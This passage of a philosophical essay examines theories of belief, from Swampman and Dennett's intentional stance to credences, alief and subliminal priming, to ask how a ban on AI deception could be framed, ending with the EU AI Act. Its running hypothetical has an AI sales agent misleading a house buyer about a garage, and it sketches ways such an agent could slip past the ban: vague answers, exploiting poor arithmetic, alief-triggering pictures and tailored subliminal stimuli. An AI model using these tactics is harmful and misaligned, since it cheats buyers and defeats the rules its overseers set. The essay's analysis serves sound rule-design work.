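Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends cannot tell the difference. But natural selection did not shape Swampman's brain, and he has never learned anything, so on the standard view of functions his brain states have none. It follows that he believes nothing and that nobody can deceive him, which most people find hard to accept.

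Dretske replied with a story about his old car, a Tercel. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a perfect copy, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. The gauge isn't broken, even if we're inclined to say it is, because nobody designed it to do anything. Dretske thinks we should correct our intuitions about Swampman in the same way. Millikan and Neander compare belief to water. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but no such water could have existed, and perhaps a Swampman with beliefs couldn't exist either. Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have beliefs, and says that his theory concerns only what beliefs are in the actual world.

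Bence Nanay defines function without appealing to history. He holds that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's traits have functions from the start. Critics have attacked this account heavily.

Davidson and Swampman have identical brains, but on the historical theories only Davidson's states can be false. So a description of a brain at a single moment, however detailed, cannot by itself show what its states mean. This is a practical problem even though no real buyer is a Swampman. The agent in the garage case works from an estimate *s* of the buyer's present brain state. To obey the new ban, it would also need to know how the buyer's states came to have their functions and whether the house has a garage.

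The Swampman case also raises a doubt about what the ban is for. If Swampman bought the house because of the remark about the driveway, he would end up without the parking he asked about, just as Davidson would. It is hard to believe that the agent would have wronged only one of them.

### Useful falsehoods

Teleosemantics ties truth to biological success, but false beliefs sometimes lead to success. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and happens to find a pool on the way. He answers that the monkey found water by luck, and that the belief did not perform its own function, which was to suit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

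It would be more serious if some beliefs were useful *because* they were false. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) distinguish false beliefs that result from a breakdown, such as delusions, from those that arise when the mind is working normally. They argue that some of the second kind, positive illusions such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, are adaptive in themselves. If they are right, natural selection has disposed people to form such beliefs.

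If an inflated view of one's talents has the function of being inflated, the new ban could allow an agent to flatter someone but forbid it to tell them the truth, because flattery would cause a state that does what it is supposed to do, while the truth might cause one that fails.

The evidence for such illusions is disputed. Millikan (2010) questions whether even positive illusions meet McKay and Dennett's criteria, and Sperber thinks that few if any of the false beliefs people get from others are adaptations. In their response, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett note that some commentators found no convincing evidence of adaptive misbelief, while others thought it obvious and widespread. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) argues that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing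 for errors that everyone makes in the same way all the time, whether or not those errors are useful. If it turns out that nothing is really coloured, for example, everyone's experiences of colour are wrong in this way.

Papineau's distinction between specific and further functions suggests a reply about flattery. The heart's specific function is to pump, and its further function is to help keep the animal alive. Similarly, the specific function of a belief about one's swimming ability might be to suit one's behaviour to how well one can swim. An exaggerated belief would then fail at that function, even if it had the further benefit of bringing confidence. If this is the right way to divide the belief's functions, a ban that mentioned only specific functions would forbid the flattery.

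## Could beliefs be patterns in behaviour rather than things in the head?

Daniel Dennett thinks Fodor and Papineau are wrong to look for the buyer's belief inside the buyer's head. On his view, a person has beliefs if we can reliably predict what they will do by treating them as a rational agent, whatever is going on in their brain. If he is right, a ban on deception could survive almost anything neuroscientists discover. But his view is unclear about people who reason badly, and it sometimes allows two conflicting accounts of what a person believes.

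### Three ways to predict

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does a rough version of this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the stove.

Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, and we can then predict what the clock will do only by using physics.

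The *intentional stance* has four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett suggests ascribing to the agent belief in all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. His main claim is that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way is a believer in the full sense, and that it believes that *p* if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief.

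The view that beliefs are patterns in behaviour seems to count too many things as believers. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so treating it as a believer adds no predictive power. But he allows that a thermostat has something like beliefs, and that would make a ban on deception absurdly broad, since anyone who held an ice cube against a thermostat would be deceiving it about the temperature of the room.

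He answers that thermostats and people differ in degree, but enormously. The simple device in a thermostat could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it ties its states to heat in particular. As an engineer were to give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it could do fewer and fewer other jobs, and its states would have more definite meanings.

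Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). He thinks the concept of belief is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A simple thermostat fails this test if one mechanism explains everything it does. The house buyer passes easily, because the belief that there is a garage unifies events that are physically very different. A remark, a photograph or a neighbour's comment could each convince the buyer that there is a garage, and the buyer could then ask for a key or measure for shelves.

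### The Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection similar to the garage case. Suppose Martians are so good at physics that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle, without ever thinking of anyone as having beliefs. They know days in advance which ink marks will record the stock market's closing level. If having beliefs is only being usefully predictable in a certain way, then people seem to have none from the Martians' point of view.

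Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who don't see this have overlooked a real pattern in the world.

Dennett imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what happens after Mrs Gardner takes a phone call from her husband. They hear her say that he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after a vast calculation that includes the car slowing down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. To a Martian without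 the concept of belief, the human's success would look like magic.

The agent in the garage case is in a similar position. It computes a 0.7 probability that the buyer will sign after reading the remark about the driveway. It might get nearly the same probability for a photograph that stops just short of where a garage would be, and for a dozen other messages. Each message affects the buyer's brain differently, so the agent has to calculate each probability separately. Someone who realises that all these messages would make the buyer think there is a garage can explain why the probabilities are similar, and can predict that they would all fall if a neighbour told the buyer there isn't one.

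Dennett points out that his own story is flawed, because a Martian who enters a contest already treats his opponent as someone who believes a prediction and wants to win. He concludes that any beings who observe, theorise and communicate must take the intentional stance towards themselves, so the Martians have the concept of belief even if they have never applied it to humans.

That is plausible for Martians who behave like scientists. It is less convincing for an agent that only calculates probabilities. Such an agent could ask the owner how old the roof is and treat the reply as one more physical signal correlated with its age.

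### When is a pattern real?

Ten years later, Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explained more exactly what the Martians would be missing. He used a computer program to print six rectangular frames, each with ten rows of 90 dots. The program alternates ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which produces five black bars, and then adds random noise. The bars are almost perfect in one frame, while another has so much noise that nobody can see them.

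One way to send someone a frame is as a *bit map*, which lists the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. If the frame has only a few errors, describing the bars and then listing the errors takes far fewer bits. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Information theory shows how the saving depends on the noise. If a proportion *p* of the dots are wrong, an efficient code can record which ones in about

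900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Describing the bars takes a few bits on top of those needed to list the exceptions. The exceptions take about 73 bits when 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and about 730 when a quarter are wrong, which is still fewer than 900. When half are wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits and there is no longer a pattern.

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It uses a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid without error.

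Some groups of cells behave like objects. A *glider* is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and an *eater* can destroy a glider in four steps. Someone who knows this can predict what will happen without working out each cell, though there is a small risk that stray debris will interfere. In principle, people could build a general-purpose computer out of such parts. A version that could also copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen about three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

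Suppose such a computer is playing chess. To predict its next move from the basic rule, an observer would have to calculate the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who takes the intentional stance only has to ask what a good move would be. The chess player is a pattern in the cells that allows a far shorter description of them, not something hidden behind them or added to them. Dennett thinks human beliefs are real in the same way. This separates him from fictionalists, who treat talk of beliefs as a kind of storytelling.

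Dennett's view also differs from Fodor's. Dennett thinks some loose version of the language of thought will probably turn out to be correct, but he regards that as a separate discovery about what in the brain produces the pattern in people's behaviour. The pattern would be there even if the brain contained no mental sentences.

A ban on deception forbids causing something, so it matters whether patterns can be causes and effects. Dennett argues that they can. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because it gives more people in New York the relevant belief. Changing the sign's colour makes less difference. One could test the remark about the driveway in the same way, by sending it to buyers from a town where wide driveways seldom lead to garages.

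Churchland expects neuroscientists to find a pattern so much better than folk psychology that everyone will switch to it. Dennett agrees that a detailed enough description of the brain would predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise. But he replies that a description of every neuron is close to a bit map, and hardly anyone would find it worth using. That gives human beings, whose time and memory are limited, a good reason to keep folk psychology, but it gives a Martian much less reason to care about beliefs.

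### Does the pattern bind an agent that can do without it?

A rule can forbid someone to cause something they have no concept of. For example, a ban on noise after midnight applies to a machine that has no microphone. On Dennett's criterion, the buyer's belief that there is a garage exists whether or not anyone describes it, and the remark caused it. So the ban on deception forbids something, and an inspector using ordinary folk psychology can find that the agent broke it.

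However, the agent cannot follow the ban unless it can tell which messages would break it. It has no reason of its own to learn to do this, because its predictions are just as accurate if it ignores beliefs. The Martian ignored them too, and its prediction about Mrs Gardner was as good as the human's. The stockbroker argument shows that the Martians have missed a pattern, but not that they have any reason to care about it.

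There are also many patterns that nobody has reason to care about. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but he thinks we should take only centres of gravity seriously, because they are useful in describing real forces. To an agent that can predict people perfectly well without attributing beliefs to them, a belief might look more like a lost sock centre.

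But a ban shouldn't depend on whether beliefs are useful to the agent. The people who write it use folk psychology all the time, and they can decide to protect the buyer's beliefs just as they can decide to protect a scenic view that only human beings enjoy. They can't rely on the agent to have noticed beliefs already, so they have to give it some way to detect them.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a different criterion, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be able to work out the interpretation. This criterion would better suit the engineer who has to enforce the ban, because a short program that took the state of the buyer's brain and returned the buyer's beliefs would be very useful for that job. A short description of the buyer's behaviour would help less, since it could exist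 even if nobody could easily read beliefs from the brain.

No actual machine can predict human behaviour from physics alone, as Dennett's imagined Martians can. Dennett notes that it is easy to predict that someone will duck when you throw a brick at them, but hopeless to do it by tracing every photon and neurotransmitter. An AI system with limited computing power may therefore also benefit from using the shorter description, in terms of what people believe and want. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems use it.

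### The boy at the lemonade stand

People who take the intentional stance start by assuming that the agent is rational and that most of its beliefs are true. False beliefs then need a special explanation. Dennett thinks they mostly grow out of true ones. If Jones tells Sam something false, Sam may believe it because he correctly believes that Jones said it and that Jones is pretty clever. The original error can come from an illusion, a failing memory or "deliberate fraud".

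The garage case fits this account well because the buyer reasoned sensibly from true beliefs. Anyone who assumed the buyer was rational would expect the mistake.

People who make mistakes in their reasoning are harder to describe. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands him two cents too little in change. If the boy is perfectly rational, he must either think that a quarter is worth only 23 cents or want to cheat. Stich's first thought would be that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head. This ordinary explanation makes no sense for an ideally rational agent, which believes everything that follows from its other beliefs.

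Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. According to the "hard line", we can't describe someone in terms of beliefs when their reasoning fails, so we have to go back to the design stance and predict the boy's mistakes as we might predict those of a faulty calculator. According to the "soft line", we start from perfect rationality and then allow for known weaknesses, such as children's difficulty with subtraction.

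*True Believers* has elements of both. Dennett writes that we begin with ideal rationality and revise it "downward as circumstances dictate". But he also holds that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. That could be true of the boy, whose behaviour may not settle whether he believed that he had subtracted correctly or just picked up some coins.

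In earlier work that Stich quotes, Dennett resisted building human error into the theory of belief. He compared doing so to adding a rule to chess that a game with up to *k* illegal moves still counts as legal. He later accepted that people learn a great deal from experience about each other's mistakes, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a framework that assumes rationality.

Stich would drop the framework and have people compare others with themselves. He contrasts two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop a dangerous operation because nobody has yet proved the theorem that would link his data to the danger. Otto has memorised the rule that he must order an evacuation when the red light flashes. He sees it flash but does nothing, and later says that ordering an evacuation never occurred to him. Neither man drew a conclusion that followed from what he knew, but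 most people would excuse Oscar and not Otto. A standard of perfect rationality doesn't distinguish between them, but comparing them with ourselves does, because we can easily imagine making Oscar's mistake and find it very hard to imagine making Otto's.

Dennett also defends the assumption of rationality by arguing that evolution has designed people to believe what they ought to. Stich objects that natural selection can favour false beliefs, and Dennett himself later argued the same in work with McKay. For example, an animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids all similar foods will be safe, even though it is wrong about most of those foods.

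The dispute matters for a ban on deception because a persuader can exploit bad reasoning as well as bad information. Suppose the house comes with a service charge of £95 a week. The agent knows that this buyer multiplies badly and will budget for about £3,500 a year, so it quotes only the weekly figure. The true annual cost is £4,940. An ideally rational buyer would work this out, so an agent that assumed ideal rationality would conclude it had caused no false belief. To cover this case, the ban has to use the soft line. The agent in the garage case could easily apply it, because its model of the buyer's brain already predicts the mistake.

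Another of Stich's objections concerns what is inside the believer. Dennett imagined two robots that act like a woman called Mary. One has inner processes like hers, while the other runs a very different program that produces the same actions. On Dennett's view, all three have the same beliefs. This would help a ban on deception, since it would not matter whether human memory stores beliefs separately or mixes them together as Ramsey and colleagues' network does.

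But Dennett admitted that it would be disturbing to discover that some "people" were organic puppets, remotely controlled by Martians. Stich points out that the intentional stance would predict the puppets as well as it predicts anyone, and he suspects that the kind of belief that matters morally involves more than being predictable. If a puppet bought the house without a garage, most of us would say that the agent had deceived the Martian controlling it. So what is inside the believer seems to matter somewhat, even if it need not include anything like sentences.

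### Two accounts of the same person

Dennett describes two people, Brown and Jones, who each use the intentional stance to predict what a woman called Ella will do. They ascribe mostly the same beliefs and desires to her, but differ on some. Each expects to be wrong sometimes. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find any regularity in the results that would improve his account.

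One day Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count this as one of his expected errors, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs. Davidson had compared such rival accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison fails because accounts like Brown's and Jones's can lead to different predictions.

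Suppose Brown and Jones are interpreting the house buyer. According to Brown, the buyer wanted covered parking and came to believe that there was a garage. According to Jones, the buyer had already decided on the house, asked about parking out of politeness and formed no opinion about a garage. The agent broke the ban according to Brown's account but obeyed it according to Jones's. If both accounts predict the buyer's behaviour equally well overall, there is no single answer to whether the agent broke the ban, and applying the ban requires one.

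The people who write the ban could choose how to treat such ties. A cautious ban would forbid a message if at least one of the accounts that best predict the buyer implies that the message causes a false belief, while a permissive ban would forbid it only if all of them do.

Under the permissive ban, an agent would benefit from finding messages on which the accounts disagree. The cautious ban avoids this but could forbid too much. On some account, the buyer might be so suspicious that even "there is no garage" leads to a false conclusion. If every possible message, including silence, misled the buyer on at least one account, the agent could not obey the ban.

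It is unclear how often this would happen. In 1981 Dennett thought the possibility of radically different interpretations of the same person was negligible in practice, because an interpretation has to fit so many different things that the person does. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy: the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to be decodable in two unrelated ways. Ella's case is less reassuring, since the two accounts of her differ over something as important as suicide.

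It is easier to settle whether a buyer believes the house has a garage than to settle Ella's state of mind. A buyer who believes it will say yes when a friend asks if there is one, ask for the key and look puzzled on moving day. Jones would have to explain away each of these, and Dennett accepts that an account can be plainly wrong if its defenders have to keep inventing stories to save it. He gives the example of someone who insists that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and so didn't think the gun was loaded.

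The ban would be harder to apply to a buyer who half suspects that there is no garage but avoids asking directly because they have fallen in love with the house. This is close to self-deception, where Dennett says the intentional stance gives no clear answer. An agent who wanted a signature without clearly breaching the ban could try to create this state by giving vague answers and changing the subject to the garden.

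## Can a person be misled without gaining a false belief?

A buyer who half suspects that a house has no garage may sign the contract without believing that it has one. A message can influence such a buyer in at least three ways that a ban on causing false beliefs might miss. It can change how confident the buyer is, trigger habitual reactions that conflict with the buyer's beliefs, or affect mental processes outside the buyer's awareness.

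### Confidence below the threshold of belief

A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the buyer starts with a credence of 0.2 that the house has a garage, and the remark about the driveway raises it to 0.45. On a common view, people believe a claim when their credence in it reaches some threshold. The threshold has to be above 0.5, or someone could believe both that there is a garage and that there isn't. So the remark doesn't give this buyer a false belief.

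Raising the buyer's credence that the house has a garage from 0.2 to 0.45 still leaves the buyer worse off. One measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a person's credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Because there is no garage, the buyer's error rises from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.45², or about 0.20. If a garage is worth 30,000 dollars to the buyer, a 0.2 chance of one is worth 6,000 dollars and a 0.45 chance is worth 13,500. The buyer will therefore pay 7,500 dollars more for the same house.

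Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition of deception covers some of these cases. With a threshold of 0.75, the buyer has lost the true belief that there was no garage, but with a threshold of 0.9, none of the buyer's beliefs about the garage has changed. Fallis and Lewis give a similar example from poker in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. A big bet can create enough doubt to make an opponent fold, even if it doesn't convince the opponent that the bettor has a strong hand.

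In *Lying, risk and accuracy*, Krauss (2017) argues that credences also explain what is wrong with lying. Lying exposes hearers to a risk of being further from the truth, and so of failing to get what they want. Someone who says it won't rain, but is 60 per cent confident that it will, imposes the same kind of risk as someone who is certain it will, though a smaller one. Krauss thinks that requiring the liar to *believe* the statement is false is like defining theft as taking property worth at least 100 dollars, and proposes instead that the speaker must expect hearers who trust the statement to end up with a less accurate credence in it.

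Speakers judge this accuracy by their own credence. If the speaker's credence is *q* and the hearer's moves from *a* to *b*, the increase in squared error that the speaker should expect is

(*b* − *q*)² − (*a* − *q*)².

In Krauss's main example, a speaker who is 0.51 confident of something asserts it without qualification, and the hearer's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The speaker should expect the hearer's inaccuracy to increase by 0.29² − 0.01², or about 0.08. By Krauss's standard, the speaker has done what liars do, despite thinking the statement slightly more likely to be true than false. The agent in the garage case is certain that there is no garage, so it should expect an increase of about 0.16.

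Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, replies with a case in which Kermit is certain there are cookies in the jar but tells Elmo there are none, knowing that Elmo is already certain there are none. Kermit is lying, although Elmo's credence can't become any less accurate. Marsili thinks people lie when they assert something they consider more likely false than true. *Gradual Lies* (2026) instead treats lying as a matter of degree, measured by how far the strength of an assertion exceeds the speaker's confidence in it. On that account, someone who believes there is no garage tells a bigger lie by saying "I swear there's a garage" than by saying "I think there's a garage".

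Marsili does accept Krauss's measure for a different purpose, holding that an attempt to deceive is worse the more inaccurate it threatens to make the hearer, whether or not it is a lie. This is the part of the dispute that matters for a ban on deception. But Elmo's case shows that the ban can't be based only on changes in credence. It should also forbid giving people new reasons to keep a false belief they already hold.

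Some lies lower confidence in the truth without supporting any particular falsehood. Roy Sorensen calls a lie a *knowledge-lie* if it is meant to stop someone from knowing the truth but not to make them believe the lie. In the film *Spartacus*, captured slaves each claim to be Spartacus, so the Romans can no longer tell which of them is. Critics answered that each false claim makes the Romans a little more confident of something false. *Knowledge-lies re-examined* (2017) proposes that such lies work by making people stop trusting anyone's testimony on the question. Suppose a neighbour has told the buyer there is no garage, which lowered the buyer's credence that there is one to 0.05. If the agent falsely says that the neighbours know nothing about the house, that credence may go back up to 0.2, though the agent has offered no evidence of a garage.

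Krauss points out that the proposed requirement suits theorists who do without belief and use only degrees of belief. This is an advantage over the traditional definition, but a ban framed in terms of credences would still face the eliminativist's objection. A credence of 0.45 that there is a garage is an attitude to a proposition, so eliminativists such as Churchland, who think that brains contain no such attitudes, will reject it too.

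### More accurate about the parking, less accurate about the garage

A single remark can make someone more accurate on one question and less accurate on another. Suppose the buyer is considering three possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence before the remark | Credence after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| There is a garage | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| There is a driveway but no garage (the truth) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
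| There is only street parking | 0.50 | 0 |

The buyer has become more confident of both the truth and a falsehood. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any false possibility, so by his test the remark misleads the buyer.

Fallis and Lewis think this test is too broad. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. Your credence that the ball is under the first cup rises from a third to a half, and so does your credence that it is under the second. Your credence in a falsehood has risen, since the ball is under only one of them, but you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis call a signal misleading only if it makes the person's credences less accurate overall.

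Fallis and Lewis accept an awkward consequence of this. Once *Photinus* males have adapted to the *Photuris* females that imitate their mates, a male can learn from a flash only that one of the two kinds of female is nearby. The flash doesn't change the relative probability of the two. They conclude that the imitator's flash no longer misleads the male, even though she may eat him.

By their standard, the agent also did not deceive the buyer. The squared errors for the three possibilities add up to 0.78 before the remark and about 0.41 after it, so the buyer becomes more accurate overall. That verdict seems wrong when the buyer is paying thousands of dollars extra for a garage that doesn't exist. It seems better to judge deception question by question, as *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) does, though that paper compares people's beliefs with what they would endorse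 if well informed rather than with the truth.

Judging each question separately brings back the problem of the cups. If the ball is under the second cup, your squared error about the first rises from 0.11 to 0.25 when the performer shows you that the third is empty. A ban on raising confidence in any falsehood would forbid the performer from showing you this. The ban could avoid this problem by covering only messages that the agent chose *because* they would raise the person's confidence in something false. The agent in the garage case could have said "there is a wide driveway but no garage", which would have been just as informative about the driveway. It sent the other message because the buyer was more likely to sign if mistaken about the garage.

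### The glass walkway

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. Many people are frightened when they step onto it, although they wouldn't have done so if they had seriously doubted that it would hold. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, says that they believe the walkway is safe but *alieve* something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

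An alief links a representation of something, a feeling and a readiness to act. People's surroundings or thoughts can trigger it automatically, even when it conflicts with what they believe. Gendler gives the example of a watch set five minutes fast. The owner knows it is 9.40, but seeing 9.45 on the dial still makes them hurry.

In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues, people watched sugar being poured into two bottles, then chose which to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labeled "sodium cyanide", though they knew what was in it. In a later version, the labels read "sucrose, table sugar" and "not sodium cyanide, not poison". People were still reluctant to use the bottle with the second label, though less so. Gendler argues that their reluctance can't come from regarding the sugar as poison, even in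 imagination, because the label reads "not poison".

An agent could use the same effect to sell a house. Suppose it tells the buyer that there is no garage, then shows a picture of the house with one, captioned "artist's impression: this house has no garage". The buyer believes the caption. The picture still gives the buyer a pleasant feeling of coming home out of the rain, and the buyer signs. The agent has caused no false belief and has not raised the buyer's confidence that there is a garage.

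Whether the ban covers this picture depends on what aliefs are. Eric Mandelbaum's *Against Alief* presents a dilemma. If an alief can have a proposition as its content, nothing clearly distinguishes it from a belief, since beliefs also come with feelings and prepare people to act. If it is only a chain of associations, it can't explain the behaviour Gendler wants it to explain.

Mandelbaum defends the second half of the dilemma with the cyanide experiment. If people merely thought *cyanide*, *dangerous* and *avoid* in succession, they would have no reason to avoid the bottle rather than the window, so they must be thinking something more like "that is cyanide". Mandelbaum contrasts this with an experiment in which holding a warm cup of coffee made people friendlier in general, not just towards the coffee. Chabris and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the work with samples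 more than three times as large, in *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* (2019). The argument about the bottle doesn't depend on the coffee result. But it is still open to question, because a rat can learn to fear one particular lever, and few people would say the rat is thinking a sentence about it.

A better argument concerns clothes that celebrities have worn. Fans will pay a lot for a bandana George Clooney has worn, but much less if someone has washed it since. They don't consciously believe that it contains an essence of Clooney. Yet they seem to combine that idea with their knowledge of what washing does, and simple associations don't combine in this way. Mandelbaum suspects that people have unconscious beliefs that contradict their conscious ones. If that is right, the agent's picture may have caused a false belief after all, in which case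 the ban forbids it.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, takes a different view of people whose actions conflict with what they sincerely say. If someone judges that all races are equally intelligent but often acts otherwise, he thinks it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. The buyer's reaction to the picture might be a similar borderline case, and then there would be no definite answer to whether the ban applies. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs are a real kind of state but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims.

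Gendler proposes alief partly to protect the concept of belief. If people's beliefs had to explain everything they do, the walkers' fear would count as evidence that they didn't believe the glass was safe, and many similar cases would make belief look like a poor way to explain behaviour. A defender of the ban who adopts Gendler's solution can keep the concept of belief, but has to accept that some influence on people doesn't work through their beliefs.

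### States that never reach awareness

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich described another kind of state that carries information without being a belief. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, and many linguists explain this by saying that speakers' brains store rules of grammar. Most speakers can't state these rules. Stich called such states *subdoxastic*, meaning "below belief", and gave two ways to distinguish them from beliefs.

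The first is access. People can normally report what they believe if they consider the question, but they have no such access to subdoxastic states. The second is *inferential isolation*. Beliefs combine freely with each other to produce new beliefs, whereas subdoxastic states contribute only to a few special processes. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule is part of English grammar, then Noam Chomsky is wrong about language. Even if your brain stores that rule and uses it whenever you hear a sentence, you won't conclude that Chomsky is wrong.

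Vision provides similar examples. The visual system infers objects' shapes from their shading as if light always came from a single source overhead. A photographer can exploit processes like this to make a small room look large in a property listing. If the listing also gives the room's measurements, a buyer may form an accurate belief about its size, but the room will still look large in the photograph.

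The ban based on teleosemantics forbids causing representations that fail by the standard of their own function, so it would cover the buyer's visual states as well as their beliefs. It might also suit an eliminativist who thinks that no brain state is accessible and freely combinable enough to count as a belief. They can still accept that the brain contains many isolated states that carry information, and that a photograph can make some of them inaccurate.

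Experiments have found that people can be influenced below awareness, but the effects are mostly small and brief. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" during films had greatly increased sales, but he later admitted that he had too little data to draw any conclusion. Better evidence comes from *masked priming*, in which a word appears for a few hundredths of a second, hidden by other images, and changes how quickly people respond to the next word. *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (2009), by Van den Bussche and colleagues, combined many such experiments. The average effect on reaction times was about 0.8 standard deviations when people sorted words by meaning and about 0.5 when they read words aloud or judged whether they were real words. These differences were often only tens of milliseconds.

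Effects on what people choose or do are less certain. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus reported in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006) that flashing the brand name of an iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but mainly if they were already thirsty. In *From Primed Concepts to Action* (2016), Weingarten and colleagues analysed 133 studies in which people saw words related to some action, either subliminally or in passing. The average effect on behaviour was about 0.35 standard deviations, which would place a typical primed person above about 64 per cent of unprimed people.

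Large replications have been less encouraging. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated two well-known studies on 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 participants. One had reported that seeing an American flag made people more conservative, and the other that seeing money made them more favourable to the existing social system. The new effects were effectively zero, at 0.03 and −0.02 standard deviations. The flag and the money were visible, so these results don't directly refute the subliminal studies, but they are a good reason to doubt an average drawn largely from small experiments.

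For now, an agent trying to sell a house would probably do better with a well-chosen remark than with hidden words. But the experiments tested the same stimulus on everyone. An agent that could predict how a particular buyer's brain would respond might find stimuli that work much better on that buyer.

### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some influence of this kind. The prohibition applies to selling or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

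1. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

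The conditions don't mention false beliefs. An effect is enough to meet the second condition, so a regulator need not prove that anybody intended to distort people's behaviour. But "decision" and "informed" are words from folk psychology, so the law only partly avoids the eliminativist's objection.

The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibition in the same month. They describe subliminal techniques as ones that escape conscious awareness, such as flashing images too quickly for people to notice, and deceptive techniques as ones that present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The second definition is nearly circular, and it leaves open whether raising someone's credence from 0.2 to 0.45 would count as deceptive.

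The prohibition is narrow largely because it requires significant harm. One of the guidelines' examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, which is unlikely to break the rule because the discomfort of giving up is not significant harm. The remark about the driveway could well count as deceptive, but a court would have to decide whether overpaying by 7,500 dollars was significant harm. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) point out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that the Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market.

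### Tone, design and encouragement

A company that wanted its agent to meet a higher standard than the law could drop the requirement of harm and forbid all influence that works through credences, aliefs or subdoxastic states, but no agent could obey such a ban. Every message has some tone, and every web page's layout and colours affect people in ways they don't notice. A cold tone influences a buyer just as a warm one does, and there may be no neutral tone.

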